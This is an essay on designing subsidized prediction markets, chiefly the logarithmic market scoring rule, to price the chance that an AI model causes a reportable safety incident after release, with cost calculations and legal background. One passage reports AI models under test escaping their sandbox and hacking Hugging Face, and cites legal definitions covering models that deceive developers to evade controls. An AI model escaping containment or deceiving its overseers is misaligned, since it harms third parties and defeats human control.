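# Subsidized prediction markets on whether an AI model is safe to deploy: what they cost and what they reveal

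## The judgment to be priced and how a market maker would price it

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoff depends on whether a future event happens. The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so people read a price of 20 cents as a probability of about 20%. Hewlett-Packard ran one among its staff in the 1990s to forecast printer sales (Roughgarden, *Prediction Markets*, 2016). In most prediction markets, the winners' money comes from the losers. In a subsidized market, a sponsor who wants to know the probability also adds money, typically by running an automated market maker, a program that will trade with anyone and loses money on average.

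A developer, regulator or charitable funder could in principle pay for a judgment on whether to release an AI model by subsidizing a prediction market on whether the model will cause serious harm after release. The cost of that judgment and how far anyone should trust it depend first on who holds the evidence and exactly what the contract pays for.

### Who judges a model now

Under the American state laws written for the largest models, the developer decides whether to release a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework describing how they review their own risk assessments when deciding to deploy, and how they use outside parties to assess the risks. With each new model, they must summarize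 the assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. The statute does not require state approval before release. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires frameworks and release reports that the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, calls identical to SB 53's. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 has companies design the safeguards and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, while government bodies check their claims.

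The evidence is therefore spread across several groups. Staff have watched the model through training and internal tests. Outside evaluators know the results of their own tests, which were limited by the access the developer gave them. State officials receive confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Little of this information has to be shared. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the complaint alleged that company officials had told the attorney general's office of more than 80 losses of control over AI agents during testing, and that the company then refused to give details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). These are one side's allegations, but they show that a regulator may have to sue to learn more. Speaking up is also riskier for outside evaluation firms than for employees who work on safety, because SB 53 shields those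 employees from retaliation but not the firms, as LawAI points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

A market would pay each of these people to move one shared number. The sponsor would not need to know in advance who is expert in what, because traders choose which questions to risk money on.

### A contract that someone can settle

*Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) limits prediction markets to events with a clear, objective outcome that people can reliably establish afterwards, and gives human extinction as an example of an outcome no one could measure. "Model M is safe" also fails this test, so a market can't pay out on it. People disagree about how much harm is tolerable and over what period, and a few months without harm prove little about the months that follow. The sponsor has to choose an observable substitute and name the source and date for deciding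 the outcome. Traders call that decision the resolution.

The example from here on is a contract that pays $1 if, within 180 days of the release of model M, an official channel receives a report of a critical safety incident traced to M. Otherwise it pays nothing. If the developer never releases M, the sponsor cancels the contract and refunds the traders. Ten evaluators with evidence about M may trade, and they may be people, teams or AI systems. The price opens at 10 cents, a round number chosen for easy arithmetic, not an estimate of how often such incidents happen. The liquidity parameter, b, is $10,000. It determines how much money it takes to move the price and how much the sponsor can lose.

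Even with a perfect price on this contract, the sponsor would still have to decide how much risk is too much. A 10% chance of a critical incident may be far too high for some models and uses.

### Ten answers, or no trade at all

The simplest way to buy a probability is to pay one expert for it. A flat fee gives the expert no reason to take care, so statisticians devised proper scoring rules, payments that are highest on average when forecasters state what they believe. Suppose the sponsor pays $1,000 minus $1,000 times the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an incident as 1 and no incident as 0. An evaluator who thinks the chance of an incident is 20% and says so expects $840. Reporting 10% instead lowers the expected payment to $830, and reporting 40% lowers it to $800. Another proper rule, the logarithmic one, pays according to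 the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

If the sponsor asks all ten evaluators, it gets ten numbers and must combine them into one. The economist Robin Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls this the opinion-pooling problem. Choosing between a mean and a median doesn't solve it, because the right answer depends on how much evidence the evaluators share. Suppose two evaluators both start at 10% and end at 20%. If they read the same test logs, the right combined answer is 20%. If each found independent evidence, the right answer is 36%, because each discovery multiplies the odds by 2.25. The sponsor can't tell from the two numbers alone which case applies.

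Hanson also cites a discouraging theorem. One might ask three things of a pooling formula:

- events that every forecaster thinks independent stay independent in the pooled forecast;
- pooling and then updating on fresh news gives the same result as updating and then pooling;
- dropping a variable before pooling gives the same result as dropping it afterwards.

If a pooling formula has any two of these properties, its forecast equals one forecaster's own, whatever the others think. The theorem rules out a formula with all the properties, but it does not show that a rough average forecasts badly. Anyone who would rather poll evaluators than build a market can fairly point this out.

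Order books instead let people trade on their disagreements. In Roughgarden's example, one trader has offered to buy up to ten contracts at 50 cents each, and another up to five at 60 cents. A seller then arrives with ten contracts and will accept 50 cents or more for each. The first five go to the higher bidder at 60 cents and the other five to the lower bidder at 50. Everyone sees the prices, reconsiders and trades again. Hanson argues for markets over separate scoring rules because rational people who start from the same assumptions and keep seeing one another's estimates should end up agreeing, so nobody needs a formula to combine their estimates.

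But an order book with one well-informed trader and nobody else produces no trades and hence no price, as Roughgarden notes. In Hanson's version of this thin-market problem, other people are present, but one person knows something about an event and everybody else knows that they know nothing about it. If one evaluator has found a way to make M help with a cyberattack and nine others have not looked, the nine would be foolish to sell to the one who has. Leaving an offer open is also unwise, because whoever accepts it next week may have seen news that the person who posted it has not.

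A related theorem implies that rational traders with no risks of their own to insure against should never bet with each other, because anyone eager to take the other side presumably knows something they don't. Ordinary prediction markets therefore need some people to trade who, on reflection, should not. Hanson treats this as a separate problem, which he calls irrational participation.

### One scoring rule, passed from hand to hand

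Hanson's remedy, the market scoring rule, is a single scoring rule that all traders share. The market maker always displays a current probability, which anyone may replace if they take over the payment due to the previous person. A trader who changes the probability therefore receives the score of the new one minus the score of the old one, and gains only if the new one scores higher.

In the example the market maker uses the logarithmic version, in which a trader gains or loses b times the change in the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. An evaluator who moves the price from 10 to 20 cents makes about $6,930 if someone reports an incident and loses about $1,180 if nobody does. This is equivalent to buying about 8,110 contracts for $1,180, at a price that rises during the purchase. If the evaluator believes the probability is 20%, the trade is worth about $440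 on average. The market maker takes the other side, so an empty order book doesn't prevent the trade. The sponsor's subsidy gives a rational person a reason to trade, which avoids the theorem against betting.

The next evaluator has to combine their own evidence with what the price already reflects. Suppose their evidence alone would have justified moving from 10% to 20%, but the price is already 20 cents. If the earlier trader had the same evidence, the next evaluator has no reason to trade. If the evidence is new, they should move the price to 36 cents, which earns about $5,880 if an incident occurs and loses about $2,230 if it does not. Together, the two evaluators would gain about $12,810 or lose about $3,410, the same as one person who moved the price from 10 to 36 cents in a single step. Each trader's gain or loss is measured from the price the previous trader left, so for either outcome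 the sponsor's bill depends only on the starting and final prices.

Hanson therefore argues that the device "basically solves" both the thin-market and pooling problems. With one trader it works as a plain scoring rule, and with many it is a market. His diagram shows its accuracy matching the better of the two older methods at every level of participation, but he based the curves on reasoning, not measurements. Two steps in that reasoning are doubtful. One is the claim that the device pools what traders know. The second evaluator can't see the evidence behind a price of 20 cents, so they can choose correctly between 20 and 36 only by finding out or guessing what the first one knew.

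The other is honesty, which the rule rewards in people who trade once or who ignore the effect of their trades on others. Roughgarden shows what can happen otherwise, using two coins and a contract that pays if both land heads. Alice sees her coin land tails, so she knows the contract is worthless, but she moves the price to 50% as if she had seen heads. Bob, whose coin landed heads, believes her and moves the price to 100%. Alice then corrects it to zero and profits at his expense. Ten evaluators who can each return to the market for weeks could try the same thing.

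With no traders, an order book is blank, but a market maker still shows a price, which in the example is the sponsor's opening guess of 10 cents. If only one evaluator trades, the price reflects one person's opinion, and possibly only part of it if that person has little money to stake. Someone who believes the probability is 36% but has just $500 can push the price in the example only to a little over 14 cents. Raising b makes the same stake move the price less, while lowering it lets small trades move the price a lot; Chen and Pennock call the choice "more art than science". A market with a market maker can therefore still be thin, and a price with little evidence behind it looks like any other, so the sponsor has to check how many people traded, how much they staked and how recently.

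### Who would rule on the contract

The example pays on an official report because the new state laws create such reports. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and SB 53 share a definition of a critical safety incident. It covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which is the risk that a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping human control. The definition also covers any death or injury that results from loss of control of a model, or from tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that make it work). It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed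 to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's deadline to report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Public access to reports | Exempt from records requests | Exempt from records requests |
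| Yearly anonymized summary | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer that fails to report | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These duties give the contract a date and a definition that lawyers have already argued over, but they don't give it a public answer. Developers file in California through a confidential portal, which the state's emergency services office (Cal OES) describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. CalMatters (2025) reported that officials may share the contents with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets blacked out. The yearly summaries will contain only anonymous totals, which can't settle a bet on one model. A regulator that sponsored the market could look up the answer. A developer could disclose its own filing, but it would then be judging its own product.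 An outside funder would need the developer to agree, before trading opens, to show any report to a neutral party.

The public can also use these reporting channels, so a trader holding contracts on M could file a report to trigger a payout. The contract should therefore count only reports that come from a developer or that the state has reviewed and accepted. Neither law lists the model's name among the items a report must contain, so the referee would have to decide whether an incident was traced to M. If a Californian developer discovers an incident on day 170, its reporting deadline falls on day 185, after the contract has expired. Basing payment on the date of the incident, and allowing a few weeks after expiry for the report to be filed, would fix this.

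Better drafting of the contract can't solve the problem of a high threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test escaped their sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. OpenAI then asked for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The example contract would have paid nothing even if the models had been on general release. It would also pay nothing for harm that builds up slowly over many small cases, or that nobody traces to a model within the window.

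Evaluators will and should account for all of this in their prices. An evaluator who sees a 20% chance of a qualifying incident, and a 50% chance that the developer would recognize and report it in time, will value the contract at 10 cents and not move the opening price. A sponsor who reads that price as the probability of an incident will underestimate the risk by half.

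## What the sponsor pays in theory

Before trading opens, a sponsor who uses the LMSR can calculate the most it could lose, which is about $23,000 for the example contract. The average loss should be no more than about $3,250, provided the opening price of 10 cents is a fair estimate. Both figures follow from the market maker's pricing formula and don't depend on how many evaluators trade.

### From contracts sold to a price

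The market maker counts the contracts it has sold on each outcome. The example has the incident contract and its opposite, a no-incident contract that pays $1 if the incident contract doesn't. Call the two counts q1 and q2. Chen and Pennock (2007), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, write the LMSR as a cost function, a running total of what traders have paid:

C = b × ln(e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

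Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a market with n outcomes has n terms inside the brackets. A trader who buys contracts pays the amount by which C rises. The price of one more incident contract is therefore the rate at which C rises with q1:

p1 = e^(q1/b) / (e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

The two prices always add up to $1. Buying incident contracts raises q1, which raises their price and lowers the other price. If both counts started at zero, each contract would open at 50 cents. To open the incident contract at 10 cents, the sponsor starts q2 about 21,970 higher than q1, although nobody owns those contracts.

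This formula also produces the LMSR's logarithmic payments to traders. Taking the logarithm of the price gives q1 − C = b × ln(p1). If an incident occurs, a trader collects $1 for each contract bought, which is the rise in q1, and has paid the rise in C. The profit is the difference between the two:

b × ln(new price / old price)

If there is no incident, the same expression applies to the no-incident prices.

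Suppose an evaluator moves the price from 10 to 30 cents by buying about 13,500 contracts for about $2,510, an average of 18.6 cents each. The evaluator makes about $10,990 if an incident occurs and loses the $2,510 if not. An evaluator who believes the probability is 30% expects to make about $1,540 on the trade.

An evaluator who thinks M is safer than the opening price implies faces a less attractive bet. Moving the price to 2 cents takes about $16,090 of no-incident contracts, bought at an average of 95 cents each. The evaluator gains $852 if nothing happens and loses the whole stake if an incident occurs. If they believe the chance of an incident is 2%, their expected gain is about $510. In this example, reassuring the sponsor takes more than six times as much money as warning it and earns a third as much on average.

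### Why the number of traders drops out

Suppose one evaluator moves the price from 10 to 30 cents, and another then moves it from 30 to 2. If an incident occurs, the first gains b × ln(30/10) and the second gains b × ln(2/30), which is a loss. Adding the logarithms multiplies the ratios, so the 30s cancel and the total is b × ln(2/10). Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that the intermediate prices cancel for any number of price changes, so the sponsor's bill depends only on the first and last prices.

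The order of trades affects who gets the money. If the probability is 30%, and one evaluator moves the price from 10 to 20 cents before another moves it to 30, the first expects to earn about $1,250 and the second about $280. Together they expect the same $1,540 as one evaluator who made the whole move.

The cancellation works only if losing traders pay. Suppose one evaluator moves the price to 2 cents without depositing anything, another then moves it to $1, and an incident occurs. The sponsor owes the second evaluator about $39,120, and must collect $16,090 from the first to reduce its own loss to $23,030. In his 2003 paper, Hanson therefore requires each trader to deposit the most they could lose.

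With deposits in place, the sponsor loses most when the outcome that happens has a final price of $1. It then loses b × ln(1/opening price). If all n outcomes open at the same price, that price is 1/n, so the worst-case loss is b × ln(n), as *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) states. With b at $10,000, that is about $6,930 for two outcomes and $13,860 for four.

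The example market doesn't open at even odds, so the usual formula would understate the sponsor's worst-case loss. If traders fully foresee an incident, the sponsor loses $10,000 × ln(10), or about $23,030. If they fully foresee that there will be no incident, it loses about $1,050.

Opening at 50 cents would cut the sponsor's worst-case loss to $6,930 but raise the average loss. A sponsor who already thought the probability was 10% would pay about $3,680 on average for someone to move the price down to 10 cents, and would learn nothing from the trade. Hanson therefore advises sponsors to open at their own estimate.

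The gap between the sponsor's worst-case loss and average loss is wider for rarer events. At an opening price of 1 cent, the sponsor could lose as much as $46,050 but would lose no more than $560 on average. Evaluators who proved that an incident was impossible would share only about $100.

### What an accurate price costs

Suppose the final prices are calibrated, meaning that incidents follow 30% of the time when the market closes at 30 cents, and likewise at every other price. The sponsor's average loss for a given final price then comes from weighting its loss under each outcome by that price. If the market opens at r and closes at p, the average loss is

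b × [p × ln(p/r) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))]

The expression in square brackets is the relative entropy between the final and opening prices. It is zero if the price has not moved, and grows as the final price moves away from the opening one. *LOPMM* (2026) derives this result for any opening price and any number of outcomes. The sponsor's expected loss is b times the relative entropy averaged over all possible final prices. In the example, the sponsor pays $10,000 per nat of information, or about $6,930 per bit.

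| Final price of the incident contract | Sponsor's result if an incident occurs | Sponsor's result if none occurs | Average if the final price is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | Gains $16,090 | Loses $852 | Loses $510 |
| 10 cents | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 30 cents | Loses $10,990 | Gains $2,510 | Loses $1,540 |
| 50 cents | Loses $16,090 | Gains $5,880 | Loses $5,110 |

The sponsor's average loss over many such contracts is lower than the losses in the bottom rows, because the price can't usually end that high if 10% was a fair opening estimate. If the evaluators' evidence takes the price to 30 cents in two cases out of seven and to 2 cents in the other five, the average final price is 10 cents and the expected loss is about $805.

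If traders are calibrated, the sponsor loses on average at most b times the entropy of the opening prices, which measures how uncertain the outcome was at the start. For opening prices of 10% and 90%, the entropy is 0.325 nats, which gives the $3,250. The average loss is this high only if the final price is always $0 or $1 and always right. The sponsor then loses $23,030 one time in ten and $1,050 nine times in ten.

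This limit assumes that the sponsor's opening estimate is right. If incidents follow 30% of such releases, a fully informed market costs about $7,650 on average. The extra money pays for correcting the sponsor's estimate as well as for telling dangerous models from safe ones. Refunds lower the average because a canceled contract costs the sponsor nothing. However, payments may have to be scaled up when the decision to release the model depends partly on the market price.

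Trading related events together can also save money. Suppose the sponsor wants prices on two kinds of incident, each with a 10% chance. Two separate markets could cost up to $6,500 on average. Hanson shows that a single market on all four combinations costs no more for the same b, and less if the events tend to occur together. If they always did, the limit would fall to $3,250. Traders could also bet on one kind of incident given the other without changing the other's price, a property that only the logarithmic rule has when there are three or more outcomes. But the calculations can become intractable as the number of events grows.

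### What a wrong price costs

The sponsor makes money on average if the market's final price is further from the true probability, measured by relative entropy, than its opening price was. According to *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015), a trader's expected gain depends on how far the old and new prices are from the trader's own probability. If we use the true probability instead and add up all the trades, the sponsor's average loss is b times the relative entropy between the truth and the opening price, minus b times the relative entropy between the truth and the final price.

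The previous section described two evaluators who had read the same test logs. The correct price was 20 cents, but if the second evaluator mistook the evidence for new, the price would rise to 36 cents. The sponsor would gain about $170 on average from this mistake, whereas the correct price would have cost it $440. It would be worse if a model had a 30% chance of an incident and the price fell to 2 cents. The sponsor would collect about $4,230 on average from the evaluators, but might release the model because of the low price.

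A low cost therefore doesn't show that the market was good value. The sponsor can also learn little from a single result, since it gains $2,510 seven times out of ten even when the market reaches a correct price of 30 cents. The accounts are more useful over many contracts, because the sponsor's total loss divided by b equals the amount by which the final prices outscored the opening ones under the logarithmic scoring rule. If a sponsor breaks even over a long run of markets, the final prices were no better than its own opening guesses.

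### Spending the subsidy at different prices

The two largest commercial markets operate without this subsidy. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that both use order books, and that one of them, Polymarket, switched from an automated market maker. Ten evaluators trading one specialized contract are less likely to find matching offers, so their sponsor probably still needs a market maker, though it can choose one that uses the subsidy differently.

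The sponsor can choose the prices at which the market is most liquid, meaning that it takes the most contracts to move the price. In an LMSR with b at $10,000, moving the price by one cent takes about 400 contracts at 50 cents, 1,110 at 10 cents and 5,100 at 2 cents. Chen and Pennock prove that, among smooth designs that treat all outcomes alike, no design is more liquid than another at every price for the same worst-case loss.

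They also find the minimum a sponsor must risk to provide a given level of liquidity. Suppose a sponsor wants a purchase of 1,000 contracts to move the price by no more than about a cent, whatever the current price. In a two-outcome market that opens at even odds, the sponsor must risk at least $12,500. With the LMSR, the sponsor would risk about $17,330, because it provides more liquidity than the sponsor needs near $0 and $1.

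Chen and Pennock base their alternatives on a bettor with a utility function, a formula for how much each sum of money is worth to the bettor. The market maker accepts any tiny bet that leaves this bettor's expected utility unchanged. An exponential utility function gives the LMSR. A logarithmic one, in which losses weigh more heavily as the money runs out, gives a new market maker whose loss is also capped. The comparison below applies their formula to the example and sizes the new market maker so that each market maker costs at most $3,250 on average.

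| | LMSR | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss if an incident occurs | $23,030 | $16,250 |
| Largest loss if none occurs | $1,050 | $1,810 |
| Contracts needed to move the price one cent, at 2 cents | 5,100 | 9,870 |
| The same, at 30 cents | 480 | 280 |
| Average reward for correctly moving the price from 10 to 30 cents | $1,540 | $1,170 |
| Average reward for correctly moving the price from 10 to 2 cents | $510 | $580 |

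The logarithmic version lets the sponsor hold about 30% less in reserve, but it pays less for a warning and a little more for reassurance. A sponsor who mainly fears missing a dangerous model should probably keep the LMSR and hold the larger reserve.

In *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026) study how the loss is spread over prices. They track the value left in the market maker's pool, which is the average amount that it still stands to lose if trading continues until the outcome is known. For the LMSR, this value is b times the entropy of the current price. If the example's price rises from 10 to 30 cents, the value rises from $3,250 to about $6,110.

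In a "uniform" design, the expected rate of loss is the same fraction of the pool at every price. For a given pattern of price changes, this keeps the highest fractional rate of loss as low as possible. It also makes budgeting easier, because the sponsor needn't guess which way the price will go. It doesn't reduce the total loss, because under any design the market maker loses, on average, its entire starting pool by the time the outcome is known.

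The right shape depends on how beliefs change. If evidence multiplies the odds, as it did for the two evaluators with independent findings, the uniform design is the same as Chen and Pennock's logarithmic one. For an event like a sports match, where the outcome depends on a drifting score, the logarithmic design would lose money too fast relative to its pool when prices are near $0 or $1, and the uniform design has a different shape. A sponsor would have to assume a pattern of belief change before seeing any trades. The theory also assumes that prices move smoothly, but an evaluator who discovers a way around M's safeguards could move the price in one jump. Moallemi and colleagues leave fitting their models to real market data for future work.

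### Taking the money back from traders

A market maker can also lose less by learning from its customers. *A Bayesian Market Maker* (Brahma, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2012) describes a program that tracks an estimate of the contract's value and how uncertain that estimate is. When a trader accepts or refuses a quoted price, the program infers what the trader probably believes and updates the estimate. It sets a wide gap between its buying and selling prices when uncertainty is high, and narrows the gap as trades confirm the estimate. If recent trades are too one-sided to fit the estimate, the program doubles the uncertainty so that the estimate adjusts faster to news.

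The team compared the learning program with an LMSR in 1,000 simulated markets with similar gaps between buying and selling prices. Contracts were worth up to 100 units. The program made an average profit of 2,081, while the LMSR lost 2,457, and the program's prices stayed closer to the true value. But the program has no limit on its losses. When the true value could jump anywhere between 0 and 100, its worst loss was 50,184, compared with 8,384 for the LMSR. In later simulations with more sophisticated traders, the program once lost about 690,000.

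Six experiments with 9 to 17 human participants showed the same trade-off. The learning program made money in five of them, while the LMSR lost money in all six. In the other, misleading trades caused the program to lose 10,589, about four times as much as the LMSR. Its largest profit, 47,232, included about 30,000 from one participant who was willing to buy at 100, the highest possible value.

The learning program saves money by reducing the subsidy that was meant to attract safety specialists. Without a subsidy, informed traders can profit only at the expense of mistaken ones. A public market may attract enough mistaken traders, but a group of ten specialists might not include any.

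*Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (Nueve and Waggoner, 2025) keeps a ceiling on the sponsor's losses but charges more per trade. Under the LMSR, a large purchase costs more than the starting price times the number of contracts, because the price rises as the trader buys. The paper replaces this extra cost with a fee proportional to the square of the trade's size, set high enough that the sponsor never collects less than under the LMSR for the same trades.

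With the higher fee, one trade no longer moves the price all the way to the trader's belief. If Nueve and Waggoner's basic version used the example's LMSR prices, an evaluator who believed 30% would do best to move the price from 10 cents to only about 14. It would take four such trades to reach 25. Nueve and Waggoner prove that the price eventually reaches the traders' belief if traders with the same belief keep coming back. In a thin market they may not. If the price stops at 14 cents, the sponsor saves money but gets an estimate less than half of what the evaluator believed.

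### Paying before the answer is public

The timing of the subsidy probably matters more to this sponsor than any of these changes. When the evaluators' evidence moves the price to 30 or 2 cents, the average cost is $805. If trading stays open until everyone knows whether an incident occurred, the price moves to $1 or $0 and the average cost rises to the full $3,250. Three-quarters of that money goes to people who trade on news that a regulator running the market would have received anyway. With the price at 30 cents, the first trader to hear of an official report of an incident could make about $12,040 by trading before anyone else.

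The simplest remedy is to stop trading when the sponsor makes its decision and pay out after the 180 days. But a sponsor that also wants to monitor M after release needs the market to stay open. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (Dudík, Frongillo and Vaughan, 2014) describes two ways to keep it open while paying less for late information.

Their gradual method reduces b on a schedule while adjusting the contract counts to keep prices the same. If the sponsor halves b to $5,000 when the price is 30 cents, the first trader to hear of the report makes about $6,020 instead of $12,040. Evaluators with new evidence also earn half as much from then on, so the sponsor has to decide in advance when evidence stops being useful.

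The other method cuts off payment for a single fact just before it becomes public. Suppose the market also has a contract on whether an outside evaluator's report, due on day 30, will find that M can carry out expert-level cyberattacks. If that contract is priced at 40 cents and the answer is yes, the first person to read the report could make about $9,160. Just before publication, the market maker switches to a new cost function that lets anyone move that contract's price to $0 or $1 at almost no cost, but without making a profit. The switch doesn't change the rewards for information about later incidents, and it doesn't require knowing what the report found.

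Both methods preserve the original limit on the sponsor's loss, but they work only for news that arrives on a known schedule, such as a report with a publication date. Incidents usually come without warning. The sudden cut-off can also fail when the news only partly settles the contracts. In one of their examples, the market covers two events and the public learns only how many of them happened. California's anonymous yearly totals could create the same problem for a market on two models.

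Moallemi and colleagues let the sponsor choose how fast to spend its budget. In one worked case, the sponsor plans to lose a quarter of its fund at a steady average rate. Information arrives faster as the deadline approaches, so the market maker has to withdraw liquidity. Over 180 days, it would have about 71% of its initial liquidity on day 90 and 32% on day 162. In another version, two-thirds of the expected loss falls in the first half, and liquidity is down to 31% by day 90. This faster schedule would suit a sponsor who needs early warnings, but it controls only average losses and relies on the same assumptions about smoothly moving prices.

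Other researchers want liquidity to respond to events rather than follow a fixed timetable. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) proposes a market maker that shifts between several cost functions as demand changes, while keeping the standard guarantees. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) suggests that a market on a release date could spread a fixed budget over the contract's life according to when evidence arrives, without exceeding the scoring rule's loss limit.

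The same paper simulated perfecting one part of a market at a time and scored the results on its own measure of market quality. Perfecting liquidity raised the score by 0.37 when it came before the other improvements and by nothing when it came last. Better information added only 0.09 when it came first, before traders could afford to act on it, and 0.33 when it came last.

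## Whether the subsidy pays for finding anything out

An evaluator who finished testing M last month has already spent the money, so any trade that is profitable on average is worth making. One who has not yet tested M will do so only if they expect to earn back the cost of the test. A subsidy that draws out what evaluators already know may therefore be far too small to pay for another test, even though Chen and Pennock describe the market maker's loss as "the cost of gathering information". According to *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021), every proper scoring rule likewise rewards an honest forecast once someone has formed it, but some pay too little to make gathering evidence worthwhile.

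### What b has to be to pay for a test

An evaluator who cares only about average profit should run a test if

b × information from the test > cost of the test

Here, as with the sponsor's average loss, information means the average relative entropy between the price with the test result and the price without it. In *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022), a trader's expected payment likewise depends only on what the trader adds to the evidence already in the price.

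Suppose a test flags 80% of the models that would cause an incident and 20% of the rest. If 10% of models like M would cause one, the test flags 26% of them. A flag raises the chance of an incident to about 31%, and a clean result lowers it to 2.7%. On average the test yields about 0.073 nats, which is worth about $730 when b is $10,000. To pay for a $50,000 test, the sponsor needs a b of about $690,000. The evaluator's results would then be:

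| Test result and outcome | How often | Trading profit | Profit after paying for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, then an incident | 8% | $773,000 | $723,000 |
| Flag, no incident | 18% | −$181,000 | −$231,000 |
| Clean, no incident | 72% | $54,000 | $4,000 |
| Clean, then an incident | 2% | −$900,000 | −$950,000 |

On average, the evaluator breaks even and the sponsor pays about $50,000, the same as if it had bought the test directly. But the sponsor's worst-case loss is about $1.6 million.

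The subsidy has to be larger when the incident is rarer. If the chance of an incident were 50%, the same test would need a b of about $260,000, and the sponsor could lose at most $180,000. At 2%, it would need a b of about $3.1 million, and the sponsor could lose at most about $12 million. A clean result that takes the price to 2.7 cents therefore makes the next test much harder to fund.

### Two evaluators who could run the same test

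Suppose two evaluators can run this test and would get the same result. Whoever trades first collects the whole reward, because the other finds the price already correct. With b at $690,000, if both pay $50,000 for the test, each has an even chance of trading first and so expects a reward of $25,000. Each should therefore skip the test if it expects the other to run it, and it's possible that neither will run it.

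A larger subsidy only partly fixes this. If b were about $1 million, the first evaluator to trade would expect to make $75,000 from trading. If the two evaluators couldn't coordinate, each might test two-thirds of the time, since at that rate neither would gain by testing more or less often. The sponsor would then get no test one time in nine. If b were about $1.4 million, both evaluators could test and expect to break even, but the sponsor would pay $100,000 to have the same $50,000 test done twice.

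Conitzer notes in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* that a sponsor who scores each person separately pays repeatedly for the same information, whereas one who uses a market scoring rule pays only for new information. The market scoring rule saves the sponsor money when the evidence already exists. But when two evaluators would each have to pay to gather the evidence, only the first to report it is rewarded, which may discourage both from gathering it.

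If the two tests make independent errors, the second still adds about 0.059 nats of information. With b at $690,000, that's worth $41,000, which is less than the test costs, so only one evaluator would test. To pay for both tests, the sponsor would have to raise b to about $850,000, which would cost it about $111,000 on average.

Evaluators can also profit from a test that somebody else bought. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) describes a contract worth $0, $1, $2 or $3. Two traders each have partial information about its value, but whatever the true value is, both estimate it at $1.50, so neither can learn anything from the other's trades. One then buys a noisy signal and moves the price to $1.20. From that move, the other works out that the contract is worth nothing and moves the price to zero. Under a quadratic scoring rule,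 the trader who paid for the signal gains 0.81 points and the other gains 1.44.

In this example, a little testing is enough to reveal everything the two traders know. Galanis and Mikhalishchev prove that if a contract pays a different amount in every possible state of the world and signals are cheap enough, the price converges to the truth in every equilibrium, whoever the traders are. That guarantee does not cover a contract that pays $1 in several states and nothing in several others, however cheap the signals are. The example contract is of this kind, since an incident could happen in several ways. Traders might all agree on a price so close to zero that correcting it would earn less than any useful test costs.

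### Trading now or waiting

Evaluators who have finished their tests may still delay revealing what they found. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) shows that their timing depends on whether their pieces of evidence are substitutes or complements. Pieces of evidence are substitutes if each is worth less once the others are known, like a barometer reading and a cloudy sky to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. They are complements if each is worth more once the others are known, like temperature and dew point, which predict rain well only in combination. Under strict versions of these definitions, traders reveal what they know as early as possible when their evidence is substitutable and as late as possible when it is complementary.

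Two tests of M with independent errors are substitutes. With b at $10,000, the first to be traded on earns about $730 on average and the second about $590, so evaluators earn more by trading first. But suppose an incident requires both that M can plan a serious cyberattack and that its safeguards fail. One evaluator knows whether M can plan the attack, and another knows whether the safeguards fail. If the two conditions are independent and equally likely, and there is a 10% chance that both are true, the first evaluator to trade earns about $1,280 on average and the second about $1,970, so both would rather trade second.

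Gao, Zhang and Chen, in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, work out the equilibrium for an LMSR when traders hold independent pieces of evidence and know the order of their turns. Each trader reveals nothing until everyone whose last turn comes earlier has finished. The final price still includes everyone's evidence, because trading honestly is always the best strategy on a trader's last turn. But in a real market with one closing time for everybody, evaluators waiting for one another could all trade in the last few minutes, too late to respond to what the others reveal.

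In Roughgarden's story of Alice and Bob, Alice's bluff about her coin works only if Bob believes her. In Gao and colleagues' equilibrium, traders understand one another's strategies, so a lie would fool nobody. Alice does best by leaving the price at the prior probability, which reveals nothing about her coin. Experiments are needed to test whether real traders recognize bluffs.

The sponsor has some control over this. If it halved b between the two trades in the cyberattack example, going second would earn only about $990, and waiting would no longer be more profitable. But it can't expect to solve the problem by choosing a different scoring rule. Chen and Waggoner looked for general ways to design a market that makes any given evidence substitutable, and their results were mostly negative.

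### An evaluator who dislikes risk

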